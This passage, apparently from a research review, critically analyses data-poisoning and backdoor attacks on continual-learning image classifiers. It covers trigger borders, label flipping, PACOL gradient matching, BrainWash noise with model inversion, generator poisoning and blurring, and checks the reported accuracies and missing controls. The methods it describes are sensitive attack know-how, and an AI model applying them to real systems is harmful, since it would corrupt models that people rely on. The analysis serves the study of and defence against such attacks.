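The attacked accuracies in the table cluster near about 10% and about 46%, and both follow from how many zeros the test set contains. MNIST has 10,000 test images, of which 980 are zeros. If the attack works perfectly, the network classifies all 9,020 marked images as "0", which is wrong, and also classifies the 980 unmarked zeros as "0", which is correct. Accuracy is then 9.8%, and no attack of this kind can push it lower unless the network also misclassifies clean zeros.

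In the 0-against-1 task, the test set has only 2,115 images, including the same 980 zeros, so a perfect attack leaves accuracy at 46.3%. This is more than four times the accuracy in the ten-class case, although the attack is just as complete.

More generally, let $s$ be the share of class 0 in the test set, $c_0$ the accuracy on those unmarked images, and $m$ the share of marked images that the network still classifies correctly. The reported accuracy is

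$$A = s\,c_0 + (1-s)\,m$$

For EWC in 2021, $A$ is 9.67%, which matches a network that misclassifies a few clean zeros and every marked image. For Synaptic Intelligence in 2022, $A$ is 14%. Even if that network classified every clean zero correctly, it must also have classified at least about 5% of the marked images correctly, so the attack's success rate was at most about 95%.

Some of the class-incremental scores fall below the floor. Umer and Polikar attribute this to clean zeros that the network misclassifies for reasons unrelated to the attack. On rotation MNIST, the formula gives the 8.85% score if the network gets 90% of the clean zeros right and none of the marked images. That 90% is believable for a learner whose Task 1 accuracy was only 73% to begin with.

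The 2021 paper nonetheless describes the split MNIST result as "below random guessing", and the 2022 paper calls 45% "essentially random guess". A network that guessed on the marked 1s but still recognised the clean 0s would score about 73%, because it would get all the zeros and half the ones right. In the ten-class task, the same behaviour would give about 19%. The observed scores are far lower because the errors all assign the same wrong label.

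Chance is an even worse baseline for class-incremental rotation MNIST. Each task adds ten new classes, so the network ends up choosing among fifty, and guessing would be right 2% of the time. The 2022 paper compares its 8% accuracy with the 10% chance rate of a ten-class problem. The difference between guessing and giving the attacker's chosen answer matters to a victim, because an attacker who can dictate the answer is more dangerous than one who can only make the network unreliable.

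### House numbers and photographs

The 2022 paper extends the attack to two harder image datasets. It tests only replay, in the domain-incremental setting. SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Umer and Polikar split each dataset into five two-class tasks. This time they also report the attack success rate on marked class 1 images.

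| Benchmark | Method | Task 1, no attack | Task 1, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split SVHN | Generative replay | 63 | 14 | 98 |
| | Replay with distillation | 55 | 15 | 100 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Generative replay | 81 | 40 | 99 |
| | Replay with distillation | 80 | 34 | 100 |

The attack's success rates on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are almost identical, although accuracy falls to 14% on SVHN and only to 40% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test images in each class, so misclassifying every marked image would lower accuracy only to 50%. The scores fall below that because the network also gets some unmarked class 0 images wrong. The formula puts accuracy on those images at 79% for plain replay and 68% with distillation.

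The same calculation shows that the network learned SVHN less well. If Task 1 is again 0 against 1, its test set has 1,744 zeros and 5,099 ones, so a network that got every 0 right and every marked 1 wrong would score about 25%. The attacked network's 14% then means that it recognised only about half of the unmarked zeros. Without an attack, the network scored 63%, less than the 75% it would get by always answering "1". On Task 2, plain replay scored 52% without an attack, barely better than guessing between two classes.

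On CIFAR-10, plain replay shows the usual sign of forgetting even without an attack, scoring 95% on the last task but only 64% to 69% on the three before it. The attack's success rate therefore needs a baseline. With only two classes, every ordinary mistake on a class 1 image counts as a success for the attacker. A clean network that misclassified 37% of class 1 images would have an "attack success rate" of 37%. The trigger would still account for much of the 98% success rate, but the baseline isn't zero, and the paper doesn't report it.

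### Backdoor or lost class?

More importantly, neither paper reports accuracy on unmarked Task 1 images from the other classes after the attack. The equivalent figure in 2020 was about 98%. Their claim that the attack does not affect clean accuracy therefore rests on Tasks 2 to 5.

That is fairly reassuring for EWC. The poison consists of marked images from the current task, and the same training data contain many correctly labeled, unmarked images of the same digits. The network needs the border to tell the two apart.

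With replay, the attacker adds real Task 1 images with false labels, and the only correctly labelled Task 1 images come from the generator. The mislabelled images differ from the generated ones in having the border, but also in being real. A network could therefore fit all its training data without using the border, by classifying real Task 1 images as "0" and generated ones correctly. It would then misclassify real Task 1 images whether or not the attacker had marked them. The reported success rate could be just as high if the mislabelling had simply made the network lose the class in this way.

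This alternative is least plausible on MNIST, where the imitations are good, and most plausible on CIFAR-10, where they are poor. The colour trigger is another reason to doubt that the network learned a backdoor. A change of 0.01 is easy to detect on a black border, but much harder in a photograph whose edge pixels already vary over the whole range. The network may still have learned to detect it. Testing the attacked network on unmarked class 1 images would show which explanation is right, since high accuracy would confirm a backdoor and low accuracy would mean that the attacker had only overwritten part of Task 1.

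### The missing class-incremental test

Umer and Polikar did not attack class-incremental learners on SVHN or CIFAR-10, because generative replay already fails there. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (Van de Ven, Li and Tolias, 2021) independently reports that generative replay reached only 17.21% accuracy on split CIFAR-10, slightly less than the 18.74% for plain sequential training. Joint training on all the data reached 82.07%, so the classifier could learn the ten classes.

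The generator is likely the weak point of generative replay. Lesort, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Models from the perspective of Continual Learning*, found combinations of generator and learning method that worked satisfactorily on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, but training generators sequentially on CIFAR-10 was unstable.

Leaving out the experiment was sensible because there was no memory of Task 1 to attack, but it means the two papers' evidence on class-incremental learners comes entirely from 28×28 greyscale digits. Replay can do better on natural images if it generates a network's internal features instead of pixels. Van de Ven and colleagues report 60.40% accuracy for this kind of replay on CORe50, a set of video frames of ten types of object, against 71.85% for joint training.

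That learner uses a fixed, pretrained feature extractor. In the MNIST attacks, poisoned data could train the first layer to respond to a faint border, but it cannot change a fixed extractor. The border would have to alter the extracted features on its own, and a 1% change in brightness may not be enough. Umer and Polikar did not attack a learner of this type in either paper.

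## Poisons that cause forgetting without a trigger

An attacker who only wants a network to fail on Task 1 doesn't need the border as a trigger. In label flipping, the attacker gives ordinary Task 1 images wrong labels and adds them to a later task's training data. The network then becomes less accurate on clean Task 1 images, which is forgetting in the ordinary sense. The attacker doesn't have to alter any test images, but can't choose which Task 1 images the network gets wrong.

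### Flipped labels

*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) tested label flipping on five-task versions of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The first three tasks were clean. The attacker added Task 1 images with flipped labels to Tasks 4 and 5, where they made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. In a two-class task, each of these images gets the other class's label, and in a ten-class task it gets a random wrong one.

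On rotation MNIST, 5% flipped images reduced EWC's accuracy on Task 1 from 63% to 33%. At 1%, accuracy fell only to 61%, a drop within the error bars. Generative replay's accuracy fell from 93% to 50% with just 1% flipped images.

The replay result is surprising because the correctly labelled imitations of Task 1 images have about a hundred times the weight of the falsely labelled images during Task 5, as in the backdoor attack on replay. A network that couldn't tell the two kinds of image apart would learn the correct labels. The attacked network probably learned to tell them apart, and gave real Task 1 images the false labels and generated ones the correct labels.

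The network in Umer and Polikar's replay attack may have taken the same shortcut. Liu and Ditzler's result suggests that this can happen even on MNIST, where the imitations are good. It doesn't show that it happened in Umer and Polikar's experiments, because the border gave their network an easier cue and Liu and Ditzler used a different kind of generator.

On split CIFAR-10, adding 1% mislabelled images, about 200 in total, lowered the replay learner's Task 1 accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 78.3% to 76.9%. Photographs of one class vary far more than handwritten 0s do, so the network may memorise the mislabelled ones with little effect on how it classifies others.

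On split MNIST, by contrast, about 240 flipped images cut accuracy from 87% to 23%, and at the 5% rate it fell to 4%. Each task is described as binary, which suggests that the network chose between two answers. If so, guessing would have scored about 50%, and a score of 4% means that the network still separated 0s from 1s almost perfectly but swapped their labels. Reversing its answers would restore about 96% accuracy. The network had relearned the task with false labels but kept most of what it had learned about the digits' shapes.

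Liu and Ditzler also claim that label flipping does significantly more damage in continual learning than in one-off training. They give accuracies only for continual learners, but the claim is plausible. In one-off training on rotation MNIST, the model would train on 1,200 flipped Task 1 images alongside 60,000 correctly labelled ones, whereas a continual learner without replay no longer sees any correctly labelled Task 1 images when the flipped ones arrive.

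### PACOL: the same gradient from correctly labelled images

Flipped images are easy to spot in another task's data. PACOL, short for "poisoning attacks against continual learners", tries to do the same damage with images that belong to the current task and carry their correct labels. It builds on an attack that Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, had tested on three continual learning algorithms. (Li and Liu are the same person, whose name appears differently on the two papers.)

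Consider one training step on task $t$ when its data include flipped Task 1 images. Leaving out EWC's penalty and any replay, the step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X^t, y^t) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X^1, \tilde y^1)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tilde y^1$ are the flipped labels. The last term does the harm. Training examples affect the parameters only through their gradients, so other images with the same gradient would do the same harm, whatever they looked like. PACOL therefore starts from images of task $t$, keeps their labels, and searches for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that solves

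$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \operatorname{dist}\Big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X^t + \delta,\, y^t),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X^1, \tilde y^1)\Big)$$

The constraint means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The distance is squared Euclidean for the MNIST benchmarks and negative cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two gradients, for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

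A match at one setting of the parameters may fail after a few training steps change them. The attacker therefore adjusts the images for 40 steps, trains a copy of the network on them, and adjusts them again using the new parameters. Liu and Ditzler repeat this cycle ten times against regularization-based methods and fifteen times against replay.

An exact match is hard to reach. For a single image, the gradient for the output layer's weights is

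$$(p - y)\,h^\top$$

where $p$ is the network's list of probabilities, $y$ the label written as a list of zeros with a single one, and $h$ the activity of the last hidden layer. A flipped Task 1 image combines a large error $p - y$ with hidden activity typical of a Task 1 digit. To imitate it, a correctly labelled 8 would have to produce both, with each pixel changing by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.06 in the replay experiments). Small changes can do some of this, and the results are correspondingly weaker.

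The table gives percentage accuracy on clean Task 1 images. The PACOL columns are for an attacker who knows the network's parameters.

| Benchmark | Method | No attack | Flipping, 1% | Flipping, 5% | PACOL, 1% | PACOL, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation MNIST | EWC | 63.2 | 60.8 | 33.0 | 59.7 | 55.7 |
| | Online EWC | 64.8 | 54.0 | 32.4 | 62.0 | 52.3 |
| | Synaptic Intelligence | 54.5 | 44.7 | 21.4 | 52.8 | 42.4 |
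| | Generative replay | 93.3 | 49.6 | 16.5 | 87.3 | 83.4 |
| Split MNIST | Generative replay | 87.1 | 22.9 | 4.3 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| Split SVHN | Generative replay | 71.0 | 35.5 | 14.7 | 68.8 | 59.8 |

With 5% poisoning, these learners lost between 7 and 21 points under PACOL and between 30 and 83 points under label flipping. On split CIFAR-10, 1% poisoning with PACOL had almost no effect, reducing performance by 1.4 points.

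In the rotation MNIST results for replay, accuracy on Task 5 unexpectedly rose from 94.5% without an attack to 97.0% with 1% PACOL images in the training data, a difference far outside the error bars. With flipping, it was 94.7%. Perhaps the perturbed images helped the network learn the new task, or perhaps the PACOL runs differed from the others in some other way. If the runs did differ, the poison may not account for all of the six-point loss on Task 1.

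Liu and Ditzler conclude that PACOL does most harm when the attacker knows the model's parameters, but knowing them seems to have made no clear difference in their replay results on split MNIST and SVHN. On SVHN at 1%, accuracy fell to 64.5% when the attacker prepared the images on a different kind of network and to 68.8% when the attacker knew the parameters, with overlapping error bars.

### Can a filter find the poison?

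PACOL's claimed advantage is that it is hard to detect. Liu and Ditzler tested it against four standard outlier detectors, each removing the most suspicious 1% to 5% of a training set that was 1% poison. The simplest detector measures how far each image is from the average of its class. They ran every detector on the raw pixels, on features computed by a network trained on Task 1, and on a two-dimensional projection of the data.

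On the digits 0 and 1, discarding 5% of the data with the distance test removed 98% of the label-flipped images but only 8% of the PACOL images. Discarding 5% at random would remove 5% of the poison on average, so the test did little better than chance against PACOL. It missed most PACOL images because a slightly altered 1 stays close to the average 1, whereas a 0 labelled "1" lies far from it.

The difference is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the distance test caught only 10% of flipped images from their pixels and 58% from the network's features. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the bulk of the data, caught 58% of the PACOL images and 53% of the flipped images from the same features, so PACOL is not stealthier than flipping against every detector. Liu and Ditzler counted the poisoned images these tests removed, but did not retrain the learners on the filtered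 data to see how much accuracy came back.

In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) also targeted a single chosen task. They attacked EWC and Synaptic Intelligence on variants of MNIST by poisoning the data of a new task. They argue that the learner can't track its performance on each task because regularization-based methods restrict access to earlier data.

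### BrainWash: noise against all earlier tasks

PACOL needs Task 1 images to compute the gradient it imitates. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement and attacks every earlier task at once. The attacker has the trained model and the newest task's data, and recovers the earlier tasks' data from the model.

The recovery step is called model inversion. The attacker starts with arbitrary images, picks a label from an old task, and adjusts the pixels until the model confidently assigns that label. Many meaningless patterns would also receive the label, so the attacker adds terms that favour smooth images. Many networks also store averages and variances in their normalization layers during training, and another term requires the reconstructed images to produce similar values.

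With these stand-ins $\hat D_1, \dots, \hat D_{T-1}$ for the earlier tasks, the attacker looks for noise $\delta$ to add to the images of the newest task $T$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \mathcal{L}\big(\hat D_i;\, \tilde\theta(\delta)\big) \;-\; \gamma\, \mathcal{L}\big(D_T;\, \tilde\theta(\delta)\big)$$

Here $\tilde\theta(\delta)$ denotes the network's parameters after training on the noisy images. The sum rewards noise that makes the network fail on the old tasks. The "reckless" attacker sets $\gamma$ to zero and ignores how well the network does on the newest task. The "cautious" attacker sets $\gamma$ above zero so that the network still learns that task, in case the victim is checking.

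Running a complete training session for every candidate $\delta$ would take too long, so the attacker simulates a single training step for each one. The simulation leaves out the victim's protection against forgetting because the attacker doesn't know which method the victim uses.

Abbasi and colleagues attacked five regularization-based methods on splits of CIFAR-100 and two sets of small ImageNet photographs. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks since the network first learned them. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, EWC's average forgetting was 5.2 points without an attack. The reckless attack raised this to 12.6 points with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 29.1 points with $\epsilon = 0.3$. A limit of 0.3 is generous, since it lets a pixel change by almost a third of the range from black to white.

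Random noise of that strength also does harm. In a control by Abbasi and colleagues, uniform noise with the same limit made EWC forget 12.2 points. Optimizing the noise therefore added about 17 points, and the rest of the increase came from training on noisy images. Optimization added much less for another method, Riemannian Walk. On CIFAR-100, random noise caused it to forget 25.5 points, compared with 21.6 for the reckless attack and 32.5 for the cautious attack.

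The cautious attack usually causes less forgetting than the reckless attack and leaves the newest task more accurate. But with EWC on the largest benchmark, 200 classes in 20 tasks, it caused more forgetting at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and left the newest task less accurate, at 11.6% compared with 16.2%. The single simulated step is only a rough guide to a full training session, so the attacker can't count on getting the balance they want.

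An attacker who lacks the old training data can instead use images reconstructed from the model by model inversion. Against EWC on CIFAR-100, these images caused nearly 29 points of forgetting, about the same as real images from the earlier tasks. Without the extra terms that make the images more natural, they still caused 23.6 points. Deleting old training data therefore gives little protection if an attacker can get the model.

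A stronger EWC penalty didn't help much either, because it reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the learner worse overall. In the 2024 published version of their paper, Abbasi and colleagues reported that the attack also degrades memory replay methods.

### Poisoning the replay generator

Replay gives attackers another route, because the generator learns from whatever data arrive. If it learns mislabelled images of a task, it will keep supplying them for as long as the learner replays that task. Kang and colleagues used this to attack a learner that has a separate generator for each task. The attacker poisons a task's data while the learner is training on that task, hoping that the network will learn it normally and forget it afterwards.

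Flipping labels alone could alert the victim by sharply reducing the model's accuracy. When Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in each split MNIST task, accuracy on the current task dropped below 20% from the second task on. They therefore put a trigger on each mislabelled training image. The classifier then learns an ordinary backdoor and stays accurate on clean images, so the victim sees nothing wrong.

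The harm begins when the next task arrives. If the generator reproduces the mislabelled images without their triggers, the classifier trains on clean images with false labels and forgets the old task. The trigger is needed only during training, and the network fails on clean images at test time.

A fixed white square would not work as the trigger for this plan because the generator reproduces it. Random shapes in random colours and positions also failed because the generator learned to draw them. Kang and colleagues succeeded by using a second network to design a trigger for each image. They also added correctly labelled images carrying triggers made for other images, which taught the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for. Even when 90% of the training images had such triggers, a detector found them in only about 40% of the generated images.

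In the main experiment, 25% of each task's images had a matching trigger and a false label, and another 15% had a mismatched trigger and the correct label. On split MNIST, accuracy on each current task was close to 100%, then fell to about 25% once the learner moved on to the next task. On split CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks fell to zero, as it did without replay. Applying an outlier detector to the generated images helped a little, but accuracy on past MNIST tasks stayed below 50%.

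These poison rates are much higher than in the other attacks on digits. With 5% of each kind, accuracy on past tasks in split MNIST stayed above 70%. In another experiment at the same rate, the attacker prepared the poison on a network with a different architecture from the victim's, and accuracy fell from 90% to 35%. Strangely, the attack worked better when the practice network was a worse match for the victim's. The choice of networks, or chance variation between runs, must matter a lot at low poison rates.

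### Blurring one task

All of these attackers have a model, a substitute for one, or data from the task they want to damage. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) asked how much harm an attacker can do without any of these. Their attacker supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the others. The attacker applies a standard corruption to the images, such as blurring or pixelation, and leaves the labels correct.

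In the simplest version, the attacker blurs every image in the task. The "bait" version blurs only half of the classes. In a task with two classes, such as deer and dogs, the attacker might blur only the deer. The network then learns to look for blur, because it can classify every training image correctly that way without learning what a deer looks like.

The experiments are class-incremental and store no old examples. Most of them use Learning without Forgetting, a method that runs the new task's images through the old network and penalizes the new network for giving different outputs on the old classes. Pawlak and colleagues also trained a network on all the data at once, with the same classes blurred. Liu and Ditzler's claim lacks such a comparison between continual and one-off training, though this one tests blurred images rather than flipped labels.

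The table shows final percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after a bait attack on the third of five tasks.

| Tasks | Joint training, clean | Joint training, attacked | Learning without Forgetting, clean | Learning without Forgetting, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoned one | 93.4 | 93.8 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Poisoned | 93.6 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 41.9 |
| After the poisoned one | 92.4 | 92.7 | 63.9 | 50.2 |

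In joint training, the attack severely reduces performance on the poisoned classes but does not affect the others. In continual learning, performance drops more on the tasks before and after the poisoned task than on that task itself. When Pawlak and colleagues gave learners a memory of 2,000 real images from earlier tasks, the damage to other tasks disappeared. The damage therefore seems to spread because the learner trains on the poisoned task in isolation.

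They also tested EWC, but it scored only 18.2% overall on this benchmark without an attack, so there was little left to forget.

Raising the penalty in Learning without Forgetting tenfold made the damage to past tasks worse, increasing the loss on CIFAR-100 from 3.1 to 7.1, but it reduced the loss on future tasks from 12.6 to 7.4. This may be because the method uses the new task's images to check what the network has retained, and the old network's outputs on blurred images are a poor record of what it had learned.

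Because the attacker knows so little, the attack needs a very high poison rate. Blurring 80% of the images in the chosen classes did much less harm than blurring all of them. A few sharp pictures of deer are apparently enough to stop the network from relying on blur. Blurring 1% of a task would achieve almost nothing, although flipping the labels on that share crippled the replay learner on split MNIST.

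### Which tasks suffer, and which tests would show it

Label flipping and PACOL are meant to damage one chosen task. On split MNIST, flipping does this while leaving the other tasks within a few points of their usual accuracy. On rotation MNIST, the damage is less confined to the target because the tasks contain the same digits at different angles. With replay and 3% flipped images, Task 2 fell from 96% to 86% although the attacker had targeted Task 1.

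BrainWash adds up the losses on all earlier tasks. An attacker could presumably target one task by keeping only its loss, but Abbasi and colleagues didn't try this. The blurring attack can't be aimed at a particular task, because the attacker doesn't know what the other tasks are. Kang and colleagues' attack harms the tasks whose data the attacker has poisoned.

The next table compares the attacks' effects on clean images from earlier tasks and from the newest task. Each of the two columns corresponds to a check that a victim might run.

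| Attack | Learner and benchmark | Earlier tasks | Newest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 5% | Generative replay, split MNIST | Task 1 falls from 87% to 4% | 98% before and after |
| PACOL, 5% | Generative replay, split MNIST | Task 1 falls from 87% to 66% | 98% before and after |
| Poisoned generator | Generative replay, split MNIST | Fall to about 25% | Close to 100% |
| BrainWash, cautious, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | EWC, split CIFAR-100 | Average forgetting rises from 5 to 25 points | Falls from 68% to 42% |
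| BrainWash, reckless, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | EWC, split CIFAR-100 | Average forgetting rises from 5 to 29 points | Falls from 68% to 26% |
| Blurring half of the classes | Learning without Forgetting, split CIFAR-10 | Fall from 62% to 44% | Falls from 67% to 46% |

Checking accuracy on the newest task would miss the three attacks on replay. It could catch BrainWash, even the cautious version, if the victim knows roughly what accuracy to expect. That is difficult to estimate for a task nobody has trained on before, because 42% might just mean that the task is hard.

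The victim also needs clean images for the check. People usually set aside part of the new data for validation, so if an attacker has supplied all the new data, the validation images are poisoned too. A network that has learned to rely on blur will do well on validation images with the same blur. Pawlak and colleagues found that their attacked networks reached reasonable accuracy on poisoned validation images but did much worse on clean ones.

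Testing the network on clean images from earlier tasks would expose every attack in the table, though it would have missed the 2020 attack that used a grey square. The victim would have to repeat the test after each new task, because Kang and colleagues' poison has no visible effect until the learner starts the next one. With 200 images from a task on which the network is normally 87% accurate, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a fall to 66% would be obvious, but the 3.5 points that EWC lost to 1% PACOL images would not.

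## Whether a planted backdoor survives later tasks

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only while the network responds to the trigger, and continual learning keeps changing the network's parameters. Umer and colleagues argue that a method that prevents forgetting will also preserve the attacker's misinformation. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) report the opposite in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*. They planted three standard backdoors in the first task of split CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the remaining tasks with Learning without Forgetting. The attacks failed after two or three more tasks.

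In other experiments, backdoors survived well on shuffled digits and less well on photographs. None of these experiments shows that the protection against forgetting causes backdoors to survive.

### No clean task after the poison

To test whether a backdoor lasts, an experiment has to plant it, train the network on clean tasks, and then measure the backdoor again. None of the three founding papers (Umer and colleagues, 2020; Umer and Polikar, 2021 and 2022) does this. In all of their attacks, the poisoned tasks include the last one, so the network was always tested right after training on the trigger.

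The 2020 results on permuted MNIST give some indirect evidence that a backdoor can survive later tasks. The sustained attack on Tasks 2 to 5 succeeded far more often than the short-term attack on Tasks 4 and 5 or the acute attack on Task 5 alone. If every new task had wiped out the earlier backdoor, the three attacks should have been about equally strong, since all of them poison Task 5. The effect of the poison in Tasks 2 and 3 therefore seems to have lasted to the end. But the attacker was still adding poison in Tasks 4 and 5, which may have maintained a backdoor that would otherwise have faded.

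Even this comparison isn't possible with the later papers. Poisoning the last task alone redirected nearly every marked image, so poisoning earlier tasks as well could hardly have made the attack stronger.

### The missing controls

Attributing the result to the anti-forgetting method also requires a comparison with a learner that doesn't have one. Umer and colleagues trained only with EWC, and Umer and Polikar attacked five methods that all protect earlier tasks. None of the three papers tests the same poison on a plain sequential learner or on an ordinary network trained on all the tasks together.

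Setting $\lambda$ to zero in EWC's loss would have provided an easy control, a plain learner trained without the penalty. This learner stays accurate enough on the split digits to be worth attacking, provided it is given the task each image comes from. If the trigger worked as often on the plain learner as on EWC, the penalty would not be the cause of the trigger's success. Testing a jointly trained network would show whether training in sequence matters at all, since Gu and colleagues had already put backdoors into ordinary networks.

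When the poison is in the last task, EWC's penalty doesn't preserve the backdoor, because there is no later training that could erase it. The penalty probably hinders the attack slightly, since it pulls the parameters back towards their values from before the poisoning.

The claim about retained misinformation makes more sense for poison in an early task, but even there EWC's protection may be weak. Consider a first-layer weight from a pixel that is black in every image except the marked ones. The squared derivative that EWC averages to get the weight's importance is zero on clean images. If marked images make up a share $\rho$ of the data, the importance is

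$$I = \rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta_j x_k)^2 \,\big|\, \text{marked}\big]$$

where $x_k$ is the pixel's brightness and $\delta_j$ the derivative with respect to the hidden unit's input, as before. At a poison rate of 1%, the penalty for moving this weight is a hundredth of what it would be if every image lit up the pixel and produced a derivative of the same size.

On split MNIST, the weight on a corner trigger pixel may not need protection. The corner pixels are also black in the later clean tasks, so those tasks produce no gradient for that weight, and it keeps its poisoned value with or without EWC. Training on the later tasks does change the deeper layers, which could still break the backdoor. But if the backdoor survived on this benchmark, EWC would not necessarily be the reason.

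### Poison first, clean tasks afterwards

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a planted backdoor survives later tasks. They poisoned only the first of ten permuted MNIST tasks, using a 6×6 checkerboard in the upper left corner as the trigger, and then trained on nine clean tasks. After training, they put the checkerboard on test images from all ten tasks. They tested eleven learners across three settings.

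The backdoor survived training on later tasks. With a poison rate of 0.1% (about 60 images), EWC's accuracy on marked images averaged 14.48% across the ten tasks. A perfect attack would leave about 10% if the marked images include the attacker's target class. The test is fairly demanding if the checkerboard is added after the pixels are shuffled, because training on later tasks then changes the weights that process the checkerboard's pixels.

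The trigger also worked on tasks the network learned after the poisoning. With generative replay and a poison rate of 5%, accuracy on marked images from the later tasks fell to nearly zero.

Part of the explanation is that the generator had learned to reproduce the trigger. Zhong and colleagues checked this on split MNIST. They poisoned the task with 0s and 1s, then looked at the generated images while the network was learning its third task. The checkerboard trigger appeared on many of them, including imitations of 2s and 3s, although no real 2s or 3s carried it. With generative replay, a network can therefore keep training on the trigger even when all the new data are clean. The generator was a variational autoencoder, the same type that Umer and Polikar used, but their faint border is much harder to reproduce than a visible checkerboard.

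Poisoning the last task worked less well. When Zhong and colleagues did this to the generative replay learner, accuracy on marked images from the earlier tasks fell by only about 30%. The poison came from the last task's own images. Umer and Polikar expected replay to have some natural defence against this simple attack, and the result supports their view.

In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues poisoned Tasks 2, 5 and 8 at a rate of 1% each. They split the checkerboard into strips two rows high and used one strip per task, so no training image carried the whole pattern. The complete checkerboard still fooled the networks after two more clean tasks. The networks may not have remembered all three strips, since one well-learned strip might have been enough to fool them.

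The attack was weaker on split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in the class-incremental setting. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the learners forgot the backdoor along with the earlier tasks, which they retain poorly on these photographs. If so, a learner that remembered photographs better would also keep the backdoor longer. This would partly reconcile the two sides of the dispute, but Zhong and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. All eleven of their learners have some protection against forgetting, so this study also lacks an unprotected control.

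### Fading in an unprotected network

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, studied plain fine-tuning, which continues training on new data without any safeguard against forgetting. They poisoned 10% of the initial training data and made sure the backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. They then updated the network 15 times with clean data that changed slightly at each step. They rotated the MNIST digits by another 4 degrees per update and shifted the colours in CIFAR-10.

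Li and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger, and on both datasets the backdoors gradually weakened while clean accuracy stayed level. To compare attacks, they define a backdoor's survivability as the number of later updates during which its success rate stays above a threshold they set at 50%.

They also prove that fine-tuning removes backdoors under certain conditions. Let $\alpha$ be the poison rate, $L_p$ the loss on marked images and $L_0$ the loss on clean ones. The poisoned network minimizes $\alpha L_p + (1-\alpha)L_0$. The proof assumes that both losses are strongly convex, which means that each is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The distance between the poisoned solution $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ and the clean one $\theta_0^*$ then satisfies

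$$\|\theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_0^*\| \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L_p(\theta_0^*)\|}{\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b}$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ describe how steeply the two bowls curve. If they curve equally, the bound is proportional to $\alpha$, so it is ten times smaller for 1% poison than for 10%. Fine-tuning on clean data moves the parameters back down to $\theta_0^*$, and the effect of the poison disappears.

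Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. Their losses have many low points, and at some of them the network can be accurate on clean images and still have a backdoor. Training on clean data then changes the weights very little. The proof therefore explains why a backdoor might fade but doesn't show that it must. The experiments are better evidence.

The two sets of results do not establish whether protection against forgetting preserves backdoors. The backdoor lasted in Zhong and colleagues' protected learners and faded in Li and colleagues' unprotected one, but the experiments also differ in their networks, triggers, poison rates and later data. In addition, Li and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step and so weakens connections that clean images never use. A fair comparison would poison Task 1, train on the same clean tasks with several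 values of $\lambda$, including zero, and measure the backdoor's success rate after each task.

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) describes an attack that treats learning the backdoor as the first task and fine-tuning on clean data as another, and uses ideas from continual learning to make the backdoor last. This makes it plausible that continual learning methods can protect a backdoor, but it doesn't show that EWC or replay will do so by accident when the victim uses them.

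### How badly do standard backdoors fail?

Guo and colleagues tested BadNets with its fixed trigger, a dynamic attack whose trigger varies between images, and a clean-label attack, which keeps the true labels. They illustrate the backdoor's failure to persist with heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's answer. After Task 1, the network relied on the trigger and classified a dog image containing it as a cat. After later tasks, it relied on the dog's face and answered correctly. With generative replay, this change came at Task 2 for the clean-label attack, Task 3 for BadNets and Task 4 for the dynamic attack.

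The success rates show a milder decline. Under Learning without Forgetting, they averaged 75% for BadNets, 74% for the dynamic attack and 73% for the clean-label attack. If these are averages over the five tasks, the backdoors can't have stopped working altogether after Task 3, because an attack that succeeded every time up to then and never afterwards would average only 60%. To reach 75%, BadNets must have averaged at least 37% over the last two tasks, even if it had succeeded every time before them.

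Some of those successes would be ordinary mistakes, which also count as attack successes in a two-class task. But the attacked networks classified about 81% to 86% of clean images correctly, so ordinary mistakes would explain a success rate of less than 20%. The backdoors had weakened considerably, but less than the heat maps suggest.

Clean accuracy also stayed close to its level without an attack, so these networks lost part of the backdoor but kept most of what they had learned about the tasks. This result doesn't fit well with Zhong and colleagues' explanation that a learner forgets the backdoor and the tasks together.

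The difference may arise because Learning without Forgetting measures what the network has retained using only the new task's images, none of which carry the trigger. EWC restricts changes to the parameters, which could protect a backdoor better. Guo and colleagues compared the standard attacks only under Learning without Forgetting and generative replay, so their results don't directly contradict the original claim, which was about EWC.

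### How much the parameters change

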